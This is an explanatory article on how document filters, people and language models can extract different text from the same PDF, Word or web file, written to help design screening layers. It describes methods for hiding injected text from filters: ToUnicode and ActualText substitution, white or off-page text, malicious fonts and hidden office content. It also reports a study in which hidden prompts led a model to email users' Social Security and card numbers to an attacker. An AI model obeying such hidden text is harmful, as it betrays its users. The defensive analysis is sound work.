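# When document filters and language models read different text from the same file

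## How a person, a filter and a language model can read different text in one file

A document file contains more than the page a person sees, and software can get text from it in more than one way. When someone opens a PDF, a viewer draws each page on the screen, which is called rendering. When they search the PDF or copy a paragraph from it, the software recovers characters from the file's internal data rather than from the drawn page, which is called text extraction. The machine-readable characters in the file form its text layer. The text layer and the drawn page usually contain the same words, but they don't have to. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, attribute this to the PDF standard, which separates rendering from extraction and doesn't require their results to agree. The separation has ordinary uses, such as search and accessibility tools, and predates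 language models.

A parser is a program that reads a file's internal structure and returns its content. A parser differential occurs when two parsers return different content from the same file. Document uploads to language models create many opportunities for one. Suppose a user gives an assistant a supplier's contract and asks for a summary. The service stores the file, and the user may look at the rendered pages. Before the model receives the document, a screening layer ("the filter") inspects content extracted by a parser, perhaps for malware or for text intended to manipulate the model. Then the ingestion stack, which is all the software that turns an uploaded file into the model's input, may use the filter's parser or a different one. It may also pass on pictures of the pages, or run optical character recognition (OCR), which recovers text from an image of the page. Users don't ordinarily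 see the resulting input.

The gap is worth exploiting because of indirect prompt injection, in which text in outside material, such as a document or web page, steers a model away from its user's task. (In direct injection, the user types the manipulative text.) Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), a law firm's alert on a case described below, attributes the weakness to the model receiving its operator's instructions and the document as one undivided stream of text. In Liu and Ming's threat model, the attacker controls the file but has no access to the user's request, the model or the software around it.

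*The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, recounts a December 2025 test. Researchers at PromptArmor hid text in a document and asked Vincent, the assistant on the legal research platform vLex, to extract its direct quotations. Vincent's answer included a web address the researchers had planted, and a fake login screen appeared over the chat window. vLex fixed the flaw after the disclosure.

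Hidden text is text that extraction returns but a person looking at the rendered page cannot see. It can be an instruction injection, which tells the model what to do, or a data injection, which adds false or extra facts without giving an order. The difference matters for filters, because a filter that looks only for commands has nothing to catch in a false fact. (Liu and Ming tested with harmless claims and planted answers, so their results concern data injection. Whether a model would obey a hidden order is a separate question, and they leave it aside.)

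A person and a machine can read different text in the same file, because the machine receives words that the page doesn't show or loses words that it does. The filter and the model can also differ, when the model receives words that the filter didn't. White text on a white page often produces both mismatches, which is probably why people confuse them, but either can occur alone. The filter and the model may receive identical text that differs from what a person sees, or a person and the model may read the same text while the filter receives something else. The two mismatches need different fixes, and a render-extract comparison, which checks that the text visible on the page matches the extracted text, is aimed at the one between person and machine. If the comparison uses one extractor and the model's input comes from another, it may approve text that the model never receives.

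### One notice under four arrangements

Suppose a one-page notice from a library reading room contains a typed line, "The reading room closes at six"; a line in white text on the white page, "Parking is free on Fridays"; and a photograph of a poster with the words "No food indoors." The white line works as a canary, a harmless marker placed in a test file to show which content reaches a given layer.

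Extractor A returns every character in the text layer, whatever its colour. Extractor B drops characters whose colour matches the background. Neither recovers words from photographs. Software that works from an image of the page gets the typed line and the words on the poster, if it recognises them correctly, but not the white line, because white text on a white background leaves no mark in the image.

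| Arrangement | Filter receives | Model receives | Reaches the model unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same extractor (A for both) | closing time, parking | closing time, parking | nothing |
| Different extractors (B for the filter, A for the model) | closing time | closing time, parking | parking |
| Filter on text (A), model on page images | closing time, parking | closing time, food | food |
| Filter on page images, model on text (A) | closing time, food | closing time, parking | parking |

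When the filter and the model share an extractor, the parser differential disappears, but the mismatch between person and machine remains. The filter receives the parking line as bare text, without the colour that would have shown it was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) argues that this loss is serious because hidden text is often suspicious for how it reached the model rather than for what it says. Its benchmark contains 29,322 generated PDFs, some with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a classifier that looks for prompt injection in text, had low recall when given only the extracted text, missing many of the injected files. The files are synthetic, so the result shows a weakness but doesn't measure how often it causes failures in practice. With a shared extractor, the filter and the model both miss the poster.

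**Different extractors.** Extractor B is more faithful to the visible page because it leaves out text a person cannot see, but this makes it a bad choice for a filter in front of a model that uses A. If the two are swapped, the filter receives more text than the model does, which may cause a false alarm but lets no text bypass the filter. Extractors can't be ranked by how much they return, though, so there is no single one that is always the safest for the filter. Liu and Ming explain that each PDF library has its own rules for filling in ambiguous or absent information, so A may return more text from one file and B from the next, or each may return words that the other doesn't. They built 25 constructions that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page and ran them on 16 PDF processing stacks. Every construction worked on at least one stack. When a construction works on one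 stack but not another, the two stacks extract different text from the same file.

**Filter on text, model on page images.** The poster reaches the model unchecked, and an attacker could put an instruction there instead of a rule about food. The white line is harmless here because it doesn't show in the page image. The Harris Beach Murtha alert wrongly claims that both parsers and OCR extract every character from a PDF regardless of colour or size. That is true of some parsers, but OCR on a rendered page reads only pixels, which is why Liu and Ming describe using OCR as designed to resist hidden-text attacks. Thomson Reuters' *when a filing says one thing to the judge* promotes the company's CoCounsel product on the same ground, claiming that it runs imported Word and PDF documents through OCR and so never takes in white text.

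The protection lasts only while the ingestion stack uses images. In a commercial web service that Liu and Ming tested, extracted text was absent for short PDFs but present for longer ones. They suspect the platform switches to text extraction above a certain length. A team that tested such a service with a one-page canary file would draw the wrong conclusion about how it handles a fifty-page contract.

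**Filter on page images, model on text.** This is the worst arrangement for hidden text. With two different text extractors, a hidden line gets through if the filter's extractor happens to drop it, but a filter that works from page images misses every line that leaves no mark on the page. A human check fails in the same way, because an employee who opens the notice to see whether the filter was right will see the same clean page and agree with it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that a detector that inspects only embedded text may miss attacks in the pixels, and that an OCR-only detector may miss content in the underlying PDF objects.

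### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming turn "the machine reads what the person reads" into a condition that one can test. Let D be a document, V(D) the set of claims visible to a person, and X_e(D) the set of claims that extractor e produces. The condition has two parts:

- **Soundness:** X_e(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- **Completeness:** X_e(D) leaves out no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

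A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. When only material claims count, soundness means X_e(D) ⊆ V(D) and completeness means V(D) ⊆ X_e(D). Whether a file passes therefore depends on what the user asks. On the library notice, extractor A adds the parking claim, so it fails soundness for anyone who asks about parking. It also drops the food rule, which matters to someone who asks for the house rules but not to someone who asks when the room closes. Extractor B is sound but just as incomplete.

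The condition has the strength of concerning claims rather than strings of characters. An extractor that returns "six" as "6" has changed nothing important. An extractor that returns every visible word of a two-column table in the wrong order may attach a price to the wrong product, making a new claim from words that were all on the page. Liu and Ming also apply the two properties to the model's output, M_n(D, q), for a task prompt q. This is stricter, because a model can receive faithful text and still garble it.

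All of this compares a machine with a person. Liu and Ming don't state a condition for a filter and a model, and the following adaptation is not theirs. Write X_filter(D) for the content that the filter receives and X_model(D) for the content that the model receives. The filter covers the model if

X_model(D) ⊆ X_filter(D),

again counting only what is material. "Material" has to mean something slightly different now: a piece of content is material if it would change the filter's verdict or the model's answer. The sets also have to hold more than claims, since an order such as "recommend this supplier" isn't a claim about anything. And the order and grouping of the words have to count as content, for the reason that the two-column table gives.

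Only the first of the four arrangements meets this condition on the library notice. The reverse inclusion, X_filter(D) ⊆ X_model(D), is a matter of convenience, because where it fails the filter may block a document over text that would never have reached the model. Coverage lets the filter check everything that the model will read, but the filter may still misclassify it. Coverage also doesn't protect the person. When the filter and the model both use extractor A, coverage holds but soundness fails, so a designer who wants the person, the filter and the model to read the same text also needs Liu and Ming's condition.

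### Precedents, and a court filing from 2026

White text on a white background began as a way to influence search engines. Site owners filled pages with keywords that visitors couldn't see and that search software would index. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, draws the line from that trick to its recent appearance in a court filing. It is the mismatch between person and machine in its simplest form. (Job applicants have used the same trick in résumés.)

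The mismatch between two machines appeared earlier in malware detection, where Carmony and colleagues showed in 2016 that disagreement between parsers could defeat PDF detectors. As in the second arrangement above, if the detector's parser doesn't return the harmful part of a file, the detector can't classify that part, however good its classifier is. In 2017, PDF Mirage, by Markwood and colleagues, showed that someone could craft a PDF whose visible content differed from the content that online services extracted from it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite it as a forerunner of the attacks on language models. According to Liu and Ming, the attack manipulated how software interprets fonts and the shapes of letters. Such a file needed no hidden line, because software read the visible letters as different text.

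The court filing that Walsh mentions is from a Connecticut suit against the New York Bariatric Group. Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, submitted two documents on July 24, 2026 containing small white text that instructed any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*, reports that the news outlet 404 Media downloaded the filings from the court system's website and found the passages there. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that its staff also recovered hidden text by copying the heading and first paragraph into a word processor and removing the words they could read in the original, which is a render-extract comparison done by hand. The judge's own finding, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in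 *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, describes the same thing, so the basic facts are solid. The accounts differ on the type size, which Koebler gives as 3 points and Mondaq as 4, and on who discovered the text. Koebler credits someone working for the court, while Harris Beach Murtha credits the judge, Walter Spader, who was going through the docket on paper.

Either way, a reader noticed the odd gap that the white letters left on the page. Text that takes up no room would have left no gap, and a PDF can contain such text in several ways.

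Elliott claimed that he was auditing the court's AI systems. Spader didn't believe him, partly because Elliott kept hiding messages in new filings after an explicit warning. In the August 6 decision, Spader wrote that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", which is close to soundness. He took away Elliott's right to file electronically and ordered him to file on paper. This also works as a technical remedy because paper has no text layer.

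The case is good evidence that people try this, but it doesn't show that it works, because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings and the instruction had no effect on any ruling. Spader punished the attempt anyway. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court that does use AI had dealt with a case in which two attorneys had hidden an instruction to the AI to go easy on their filing. According to Mondaq, the court's system, Galileu, flagged the passage and stopped it before the model processed it, and the court fined the attorneys 10% of the amount in dispute, about R$84,000.

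## How PDFs give different text to different parsers

A PDF describes each page with a content stream, a list of commands for what to draw and where. To draw a word, the commands set a font and a position and supply a string of character codes. Each code is a number that selects a glyph, the shape drawn on the page, and a font can number its glyphs in any order. A PDF that includes only the thirty characters it uses might number them from 1 to 30, so that code 7 draws an "R". The page still looks right because a viewer needs only the glyph's shape to draw it.

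When someone searches the page for "Room R", the software has to turn code 7 into a character in Unicode, the standard that gives every character its own number. It looks up that character in a different part of the file from the glyph. ISO's *Document management*, the standard for PDF 2.0, covers text extraction and rendering in separate clauses.

### From character code to Unicode

Liu and Ming describe the order in which an extractor looks for the Unicode character:

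1. If the font has a ToUnicode map, which is a table that pairs character codes with Unicode text, the extractor uses it.
2. If there is no map, the extractor looks up the code in the font's encoding, which gives the name of a glyph. It then looks up that name in the Adobe Glyph List, which pairs names with Unicode characters.
3. If there is no encoding either, the extractor treats the code itself as a Unicode number.

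The page shows "R" for code 7 in the font above in every case, but the extracted text can differ. A correct ToUnicode map gives "R". Without the map, the encoding gives the glyph's name, and if that name is "R", the result is the same. But software can give a glyph any name, such as "g7", and a made-up name isn't in the list. With neither a map nor an encoding, the extractor takes 7 as a Unicode number, which gives a control character that doesn't print.

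Real extractors follow this order loosely. Poppler, an open-source PDF library, fills in a table from the glyph names and then overwrites it with the ToUnicode map, so a character missing from the map keeps the value from its glyph name. A library that ignored the names once it found a map would return something else for that character. If every method fails, the PDF standard lets the program choose a character. So two extractors can return different text without either having a bug.

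This happens in ordinary files too. Apryse, which makes PDF software, explained to a user on its support forum that a book's text came out as garbage because the book used a custom font encoding, and suggested that the author may have wanted to prevent text extraction. Copying the text from Adobe Acrobat also produced garbage.

According to the blog post *Dotting the t's and crossing the i's is more work than that* (2010), the archival format PDF/A-2 has a conformance level that requires every piece of text, visible or not, to have a Unicode value. This partly solves the problem, because extractors have to infer fewer characters. The values can still be wrong, since a file with a complete but false ToUnicode map would have a value for every character.

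The post mentions another way to supply the value, called ActualText. It is attached to a stretch of the page rather than to a font, and it specifies the text that stretch stands for. PDF includes it for accessibility and copying. For example, if a chapter opens with an ornamental initial that is a drawing, ActualText can supply the letter. An extractor that supports ActualText returns the specified text and ignores the codes underneath, while one that doesn't support it follows the three steps as usual.

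### The four families of gaps

Liu and Ming call their 25 constructions extraction gaps and sort them into four families: three use replacement text, eleven use hidden text, three depend on reading order and eight depend on how extractors decode fonts. In the 14 that don't use hidden text, everything on the page is visible but some extractors still return different text, so a filter that removes hidden text has nothing to remove.

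A PDF can use a ToUnicode map or ActualText to give an extractor different text from what the page shows. Suppose the library notice from the previous section also says "Use Room R." If the ToUnicode map pairs the code for "R" with "A", the page shows "Room R" and the extractor returns "Room A". The map covers the whole font, so every other "R" in that font changes too, and "Rules" becomes "Aules". ActualText can replace a single word. The notice can show "The reading room closes at six" while the ActualText for the last word is "nine". ActualText can also apply to single characters, but some extractors handle this only in part and return a half-replaced word or odd spacing. Nobody sees "nine" on the page, but a hidden-text filter has no extra line to find because "nine" takes the place of the visible word.

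**Hidden text.** A PDF can contain text that readers can't see, such as the white line about parking. The text can match the background, be fully transparent, be too small to read, or be scaled to no height or almost no width. It can lie beyond the edge of the page, under an opaque shape or on a layer that is switched off. PDF also has a mode that paints no glyphs, which isn't suspicious in itself because scanning software uses it to put searchable text behind a page image. Clipping, which limits drawing to one area of the page, can also hide text that falls outside the area or serves as its outline. In all eleven cases, the character codes are still in the content stream, so an extractor that decodes them without working out what a viewer would paint will return the hidden text.

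**Reading order.** The drawing commands give each word a position, so they can come in any order. Imagine that the notice has a table of closing times, with the floors on the left and the times on the right:

| Floor | Closes at |
|---|---|
| Ground floor | six |
| First floor | |
| Archive | noon |

A person reads a table of closing times across each row. If the file draws the left column before the right one, an extractor that follows the file's order returns "Ground floor, First floor, Archive, six, noon", and a model may wrongly conclude that the first floor closes at noon. An extractor that works out the reading order from the positions of the words can avoid this error. The error need not be deliberate, since the order of the drawing commands often reflects only how the program generated the PDF.

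**Font decoding.** Some differences between parsers arise in the later steps of the search for a Unicode character. In one of Liu and Ming's files, the page shows "ABC" in a font that has no ToUnicode map and assigns its codes to named glyphs in a jumbled order. They ran the file through seven PDF loaders for LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. Three loaders returned "ABC", one returned "CAB", two returned the names of the glyphs and one returned nothing. This is a parser differential in the strict sense, because the difference is between programs. Comparing the letters in sequence would distinguish "CAB" from "ABC". Liu and Ming claim that no comparison of the two texts would do so, because they have the same letters, but that is true only of comparisons that ignore order.

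Parsers can also disagree about composite fonts, which can hold very large character sets. If some of the font's descriptive entries are missing, viewers usually still draw the page, but extractors fall back on different rules. Some read the bytes in pairs and return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters where the page shows English. A missing ToUnicode map is weak evidence of an attack, though, because papers typeset in LaTeX often lack one.

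### Fonts that draw the wrong letter

A false ToUnicode map changes the text that software extracts but not how the page looks. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse, in which the character codes keep their usual meaning but the page looks different. A TrueType font contains a table that maps each character code to a glyph, so the code for "a" normally produces the shape of an "a". In what they call a malicious font, the code maps to some other shape, so a sentence that software reads as an instruction can appear on the screen as a harmless one. The shape can also be blank, which makes the text invisible. In *PhantomLint*, a paper on detecting hidden prompts, Murray (2025) built a test font with blank glyphs.

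If the filter and the model both read the character codes, they receive the same words, so the filter has a fair chance of recognising an instruction. The danger is greater if the filter works from page images or doesn't read the text at all. Xiong and colleagues scanned their fonts with 60 antivirus products, and none flagged them. They think this is because antivirus software looks for executable code and known malware, and doesn't compare character codes with the shapes the font displays.

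Xiong and colleagues also used the fonts to hide prompts in PDFs and web pages, which language models then processed. In one group of tests, an attack succeeded if the model passed on a planted company slogan or political view. In PDFs, 70% of the slogan attacks and 63% of the political ones succeeded, compared with 47% and 20% in web pages. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to interference from the markup in web pages. But their success rate doesn't separate whether the text reached the model from whether the model acted on it, and a drop in either could explain the lower rates in web pages.

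The same difficulty affects the claim that newer models are more vulnerable. GPT-4.1 had success rates of 77% for slogans and 80% for political views, compared with about 50% for Claude 3 Haiku and 39% for Claude 3 Sonnet. But the models come from two companies, which may extract text differently, so the comparison isn't only between older and newer models. All three models are also long out of date.

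In another group of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had access to a Gmail account, and the hidden prompt told it to send details from the user's earlier conversation to the attacker. Xiong and colleagues ran 60 tests for each type of data. When the prompt asked for the data directly, the model sent names in half of the tests and never sent Social Security or credit card numbers. When the prompt presented the request as the user's own, the model sent Social Security numbers in 20% of tests and credit card numbers in 30%. Xiong and colleagues call the wording of the prompt decisive, but in their regression its effect is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.755), and only the sensitivity of the data has a clear effect. For defenders, the important result is that hidden text can make a model take an action, such as sending an email, as well as write a bad summary.

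### Text that isn't part of the page

A PDF can also contain text that no drawing command refers to. The PDF Association's *About the Portable Document Format* mentions that a PDF may include metadata and attached files. Metadata is information about the document, such as its title and author, and an attachment is a complete file inside the PDF. Annotations, such as comments and notes, can also contain text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian name them as a place for hidden instructions and add that software may discard annotations when it converts a PDF to plain text.

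Liu and Ming catalogued only differences between the drawn page and its extracted text, so their catalogue doesn't cover differences between parsers. They also tried their static scanner on samples from an open-source toolkit for testing such attacks. The two samples it missed used metadata and zero-width Unicode characters, which take up no room on the page. The scanner wasn't designed to detect either technique.

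A filter and a model can receive different text even if their parsers decode every glyph correctly, because the parsers may read different parts of the file. Suppose the parking line is in the subject field of the notice's metadata. A filter that extracts only the page text misses it, but the model receives it if the ingestion stack puts the title and subject above the text it gives the model. Attachments can cause the same problem, and an attached spreadsheet or web page also needs its own parser, which may miss some of its text.

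### How Liu and Ming found the gaps

Liu and Ming began with the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables that lists the objects in a PDF and the values they may take. They had a language model search the tables for places where two reasonable programs might behave differently, and treated its proposals as guesses to test. From these guesses they generated 532 groups of test files, each containing several variants of one idea, and ran them through open-source PDF engines.

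In 154 groups, at least two engines drew visibly different pages or returned different text (differences in spacing didn't count). The extracted text differed in 72 of these. Many of these shared a cause, so Liu and Ming merged them and built one representative file for each cause. They kept a file only if the page looked stable, the extracted text wasn't empty and differed from the page, and a single mechanism explained the difference. That left the 25 gaps, 14 of which had no direct counterpart that they could find in earlier attacks on language models through PDFs.

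They don't claim that the catalogue is complete, and it may be missing some cases because the procedure dropped a group early if every engine returned the same text, even if that text was wrong. This omission matters less for comparing a filter with a model than for comparing people with machines, because such a file gives the filter and the model the same text.

Liu and Ming tested 16 processing stacks, using a one-page file with its own canary for each gap. Ten of the stacks both draw pages and extract text, so Liu and Ming compared the text with the same program's picture of the page, first by OCR and then by eye. The other six (PyPDF, PDFMiner, LlamaParse, OpenDataLoader, Docling and Unstructured) produce text for other software. For these, Liu and Ming recorded whether the output contained the canary or the wrong text they expected. The table gives the number of stacks that exposed a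 gap, with a range where a family has several gaps.

| Kind of gap | Number of gaps | Exposed by, of the 10 that draw and extract | Exposed by, of the 6 text pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement through ToUnicode | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Replacement through ActualText | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Hidden text | 11 | 3 to 10 | 4 to 6 |
| Reading order | 3 | 3 to 6 | 1 to 3 |
| Font decoding | 8 | 2 to 9 | 1 to 5 |

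Adobe Acrobat exposed the fewest of the 25 gaps, with 9. PDFium, the PDF engine in Chrome, exposed the most, with 22. PyPDF, a Python library, exposed 20. LlamaParse exposed 10, the fewest of the text pipelines.

An extractor can have a low total and still be unsafe, because Liu and Ming counted failures separately from gaps and correct results. Acrobat, for example, failed to export the text of several font-decoding files. A team that uses such an extractor in a filter has to decide what happens to a file that produces an error. If the filter lets the file through, the gap is as bad as any other.

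The totals also don't show which extractors would work well together, because two programs that each expose 17 gaps may expose different ones. Liu and Ming needed only four of the gaps, combined in one test file, to get a different set of outputs from each of the 16 stacks. Any two stacks therefore read at least one file differently, so none can perfectly replace another as the model's filter.

### Two files that a filter could approve by mistake

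The ActualText results are the clearest example. In both ActualText tests, all six text pipelines returned the visible text instead of the replacement. When Liu and Ming tested GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's API in March 2026, it repeated replacement text from all three gaps in that family, including the two that use ActualText.

Suppose a company screens uploads with PyPDF and then sends the original PDF to GPT-5.4. Someone uploads the notice that shows "six" but declares "nine". The filter receives "closes at six" and approves the file, but the service gives the model "closes at nine". In the notation of the previous section, X_model(D) contains a claim that isn't in X_filter(D), so the filter doesn't cover the model. If the notice declared an instruction instead of "nine", that instruction would reach the model without being screened.

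This is an inference from two sets of results. Liu and Ming compared machines with people and never placed a filter in front of a model. The pipelines read short canary files while GPT-5.4 read longer documents, although both used the same mechanisms. The results also do not show whether the model would obey an order delivered this way.

Swapping the extractors was enough for the white line, but it doesn't solve the problem here because ActualText replaces one word with another. If the filter supports ActualText and the model receives the visible text, the filter gets "nine" when the model gets "six", and coverage fails again. This could happen with Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on a user's own computer, because their PDF extractors ignore ActualText. The filter would need both versions of the word to be sure of having the one that reaches the model.

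Murray describes the other case, in which pdftotext, a common command-line extractor, leaves out two kinds of hidden text that ChatGPT could still read in August 2025. One is text on a switched-off layer, and the other is text outside the MediaBox, the outer boundary that a PDF sets for a page. If the parking line is on a switched-off layer, a person looking at the page and a filter using pdftotext both get only the closing time, while the model gets both lines. Unlike in the ActualText case, the comparison between an extractor and a model service is Murray's own.

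His only evidence for what ChatGPT could read is a single saved conversation. He also says that ChatGPT interprets the content stream directly, but the conversation can't establish this, because an ordinary extractor that ignored layers and page boundaries would give the same result. Liu and Ming's later tests do support his observation that the hidden text got through. Hidden text reached GPT-5.4 through all eleven gaps, including switched-off layers and text beyond the page. GPT-5.5 still received text on switched-off layers but no longer received text beyond the page, so his page-boundary example may be out of date for OpenAI's service.

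Murray faced the same problem in his own detector, which uses the PyMuPDF library to find blocks of text. PyMuPDF skips text on switched-off layers, so his program first turns every layer on and enlarges the page boundary. A filter can do the same to extract at least the text that these two methods would otherwise hide.

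## Hidden and embedded content in office files and web pages

A PDF mostly records what to draw and where, whereas a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file records what each piece of content is, such as a heading, a comment or a formula. The program that opens the file works out the page layout. The file (.docx, .xlsx or .pptx) is a ZIP archive of smaller files called parts. Most parts are XML, which is text with tags that label each piece of content. In a Word file, one part contains the body text, and others contain the styles, comments, footnotes, headers and document properties. Further parts list the relationships between them, such as which image goes where in the text.

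Word assembles the parts of a file into the document that a person sees. A converter, a parser that turns an office file into text for other software, usually reads only some of those parts, and different converters read different parts.

*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 constructions for which Office's normal editing view showed only the harmless text while at least one of 13 extraction tools returned the planted text. Twelve are in Excel, eight in Word and one in PowerPoint. White text and tiny text didn't count, because Office still draws them. Side Liu and Jiang Ming, who wrote the PDF study described above, also worked on this one. As in that study, the team built test files from a language model's suggestions, this time drawn from the specification for office files.

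### What converters keep and drop

Word has a font setting that hides text without deleting it. A teacher might use it to keep answers in a worksheet file but out of the printed copy. All nine tools that read Word files returned the hidden text. Hidden text was the only one of the eight Word constructions on which the tools all agreed.

Excel users can hide rows, columns or whole sheets. All eight tools that read Excel files returned hidden columns. Six returned hidden sheets, while LibreOffice and Docling left them out. Hidden sheets often contain lookup tables that the visible formulas use, so a filter that deletes them may break the rest of the workbook.

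An Excel cell can also store both a formula and its last result. Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file, but a converter may return the stored result. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Excel showed 57,299, but the extracted text had 92,874 in its place, much as ActualText can replace the visible text in a PDF. All eight tools returned the planted value in this test.

Alternative text is a description of an image, added for people who use screen readers (programs that read a page aloud). It doesn't appear on the page, and only two of the nine Word tools returned it. Here the tools that drop it are arguably less faithful, because a good description gives the model information about an image that it would otherwise miss. But the file format doesn't require the description to match the image.

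Liu and colleagues didn't test comments, tracked deletions, document properties or embedded files, and they excluded speaker notes because PowerPoint shows them in an area of their own. All five can still separate a filter from a model:

- **Comments** have their own part in a Word file, so a converter that reads only the body drops them. Reviewers use them for questions and objections that may matter more than the text.
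- **Tracked deletions** stay in the file until someone accepts the change. If the parties to a contract strike out an old price, a converter that collects all the text may return it as though it still applied.
- **Speaker notes** often contain most of what the presenter plans to say, so a summary without them can be poor. Someone who watches only the slides never sees them.
- **Document properties**, the counterpart of a PDF's metadata, help with search and filing.
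- **Embedded files** need their own converter, like attachments in a PDF. The workbook behind a chart in a Word report, for instance, may contain many more figures than the chart shows.

### One Word file through two converters

Suppose the library publishes its notice as a Word file. The file has the typed line about closing time, the line about parking, now marked hidden, and a text box beyond the edge of the page containing "The lift is out of order." It also has the photograph of the poster, with the alternative text "Poster about food", and a link with the words "House rules". The table shows what a person would see in Word and what two converters would return, based on Liu and colleagues' results. Python-docx is a programming library for Word files, and markitdown is Microsoft's converter for preparing documents for language models.

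| Content | Person in Word | python-docx | markitdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The reading room closes at six" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Parking is free on Fridays" (marked hidden) | no | yes | yes |
| "The lift is out of order" (beyond the page) | no | no | yes |
| "No food indoors" (words in the photograph) | yes | no | no |
| "Poster about food" (alternative text) | no | no | yes |
| Web address behind "House rules" | no | no | yes |

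If the filter uses python-docx and the model receives markitdown's output, the line about the lift, the alternative text and the web address reach the model unscreened. Both converters are in common use. Liu and colleagues traced the default settings of sixteen open-source AI projects and found that Haystack and RAGFlow read Word files with python-docx, while AutoGen and GraphRAG use markitdown.

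Swapping the two would solve the problem for this file, since markitdown returns everything that python-docx does. But as with PDF extractors, two converters may each return text that the other drops. A Word file can store several versions of the same content for programs that support different features, and Word displays only one. The converter docx2txt returned text from the unused versions but not alt text or table descriptions. Pandoc, another converter, did the opposite.

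A filter and an ingestion stack can get different text from the same file even if both use pandoc, because the result depends on the version and the output format. Pandoc 3.8.3 missed the text box beyond the page in every test file, while pandoc 3.10 returned it in every one. Pandoc includes link addresses when it produces Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) but drops them when it produces plain text.

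Liu and colleagues then put the 21 constructions into 210 documents based on financial reports and asked language models about them. The planted text was a wrong figure or a false disclosure, so this was data injection. Four APIs that accept office files repeated the planted text as fact in 48% to 76% of trials, and seven web chatbots did so in 52% to 76%. When Liu and colleagues removed the planted text and asked again, it never appeared in an answer. The percentages give all 21 constructions equal weight, so they don't estimate how often a real document would mislead a model.

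How a file reached the model mattered more than which model read it. Three Claude models that share the same document software repeated planted text from the same 16 constructions. Five constructions worked on GLM 5.2 through its website but not through its API. GPT-5.5's API was inconsistent even with the same file, returning text marked hidden in only a few of a hundred runs, so a single canary test would probably miss it.

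A filter that rejected every file containing one of these constructions would have rejected 17.5% of a sample of 4,263 ordinary office files. Alternative text and hidden columns were among the most common. Sixteen of the 21 constructions were absent or appeared in under 2% of the files for their format, so finding one of those is a better reason to inspect a file more closely.

### Tests on document loaders

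Many converters are used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model passages that match the user's question. A data loader converts each document before it enters the collection. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested five popular loaders on Word, HTML and PDF files, using 19 techniques for hiding or disguising text. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The paper also reports high success rates against six complete RAG systems, including NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

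The 74.4% figure combines two kinds of attack. Content injection adds text that people can't see, for example by making it transparent or giving it zero size. Content obfuscation changes the characters in a word so that software reads something else, while people can still read the original word. The study's software, Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, obfuscates words with invisible characters, added accents, characters that reverse text direction, and lookalike letters from other alphabets.

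An injection gives the model extra text, while an obfuscation may stop it from receiving text that everyone else can read. The figure therefore isn't the share of hidden messages that reached a model. Obfuscation can also defeat a keyword filter that receives the same characters as the model, because the model may recognise a disguised word that the filter can't match.

### Four views of a web page

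Software can read a web page at several stages between the server and the screen. The raw HTML is the text the server sends. The browser turns it into a document tree, a structured version of the page that scripts can change, so the tree may contain an article that the raw HTML doesn't. The browser then uses the tree and the styling to build an accessibility tree, which lists the text, images and controls for screen readers, and to draw the page, which a screenshot captures. An AI agent that operates a browser may receive one or several of these views.

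| Content | Raw HTML | Document tree after scripts run | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | yes | yes, as a comment | no | no |
| Text that styling switches off | yes | yes | usually not | no |
| Text positioned off the screen | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Transparent text | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alternative text for an image | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Page description in the metadata | yes | yes | no | no |
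| Invisible Unicode characters | yes | yes | usually | no |
| Visible text that a script fetches | no | yes | yes | yes |

A filter that works from the raw HTML reads most of the hidden text but misses any text a script fetches later. If the model receives the document tree after scripts have run, it gets that text unscreened, even though the text is visible on the page. A filter that works from screenshots reads visible text but misses hidden text, as it does with PDFs.

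Two programs can also extract different text from the same document tree. Browsers have one command that omits text the page's styling tells the browser not to display, and another that includes it. Both return text that is off the screen or in a transparent colour. Murray lists other ways to hide text that stays in the tree, such as covering it with an image or clipping it to an area of zero size. His detector compares each piece of text with a screenshot. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tests comments, metadata, hidden styling and invisible characters in HTML résumés.

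Most hidden text on web pages is there for a good reason. Sites hide menus, tabs and answers to common questions until the visitor opens them. Visitors can then read this text, so a filter that deletes it may remove something the user wants to ask about. Off-screen text often helps blind visitors, for instance with a link that skips the menu and goes straight to the article. This text belongs in the accessibility tree, and removing it would make the page worse for the people who rely on that tree.

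The same features can carry instructions to an AI agent. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, a 2026 benchmark for RAG systems that read social media and similar pages, cites earlier tests in which text of this kind manipulated browser agents. It mentions text set not to display, off-screen text, alternative text, and ARIA labels, which name buttons and other controls for screen readers. The tests are evidence that browser agents can fail in this way, but they don't measure how often agents meet such text on live pages.

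The site that displays a document can change which text is hidden. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removes styling instructions from a project's README, the introductory page that visitors see first. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports that other sites that republish the README may apply those instructions. A passage that is visible on GitHub can therefore be hidden on a documentation site.

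### Invisible Unicode characters

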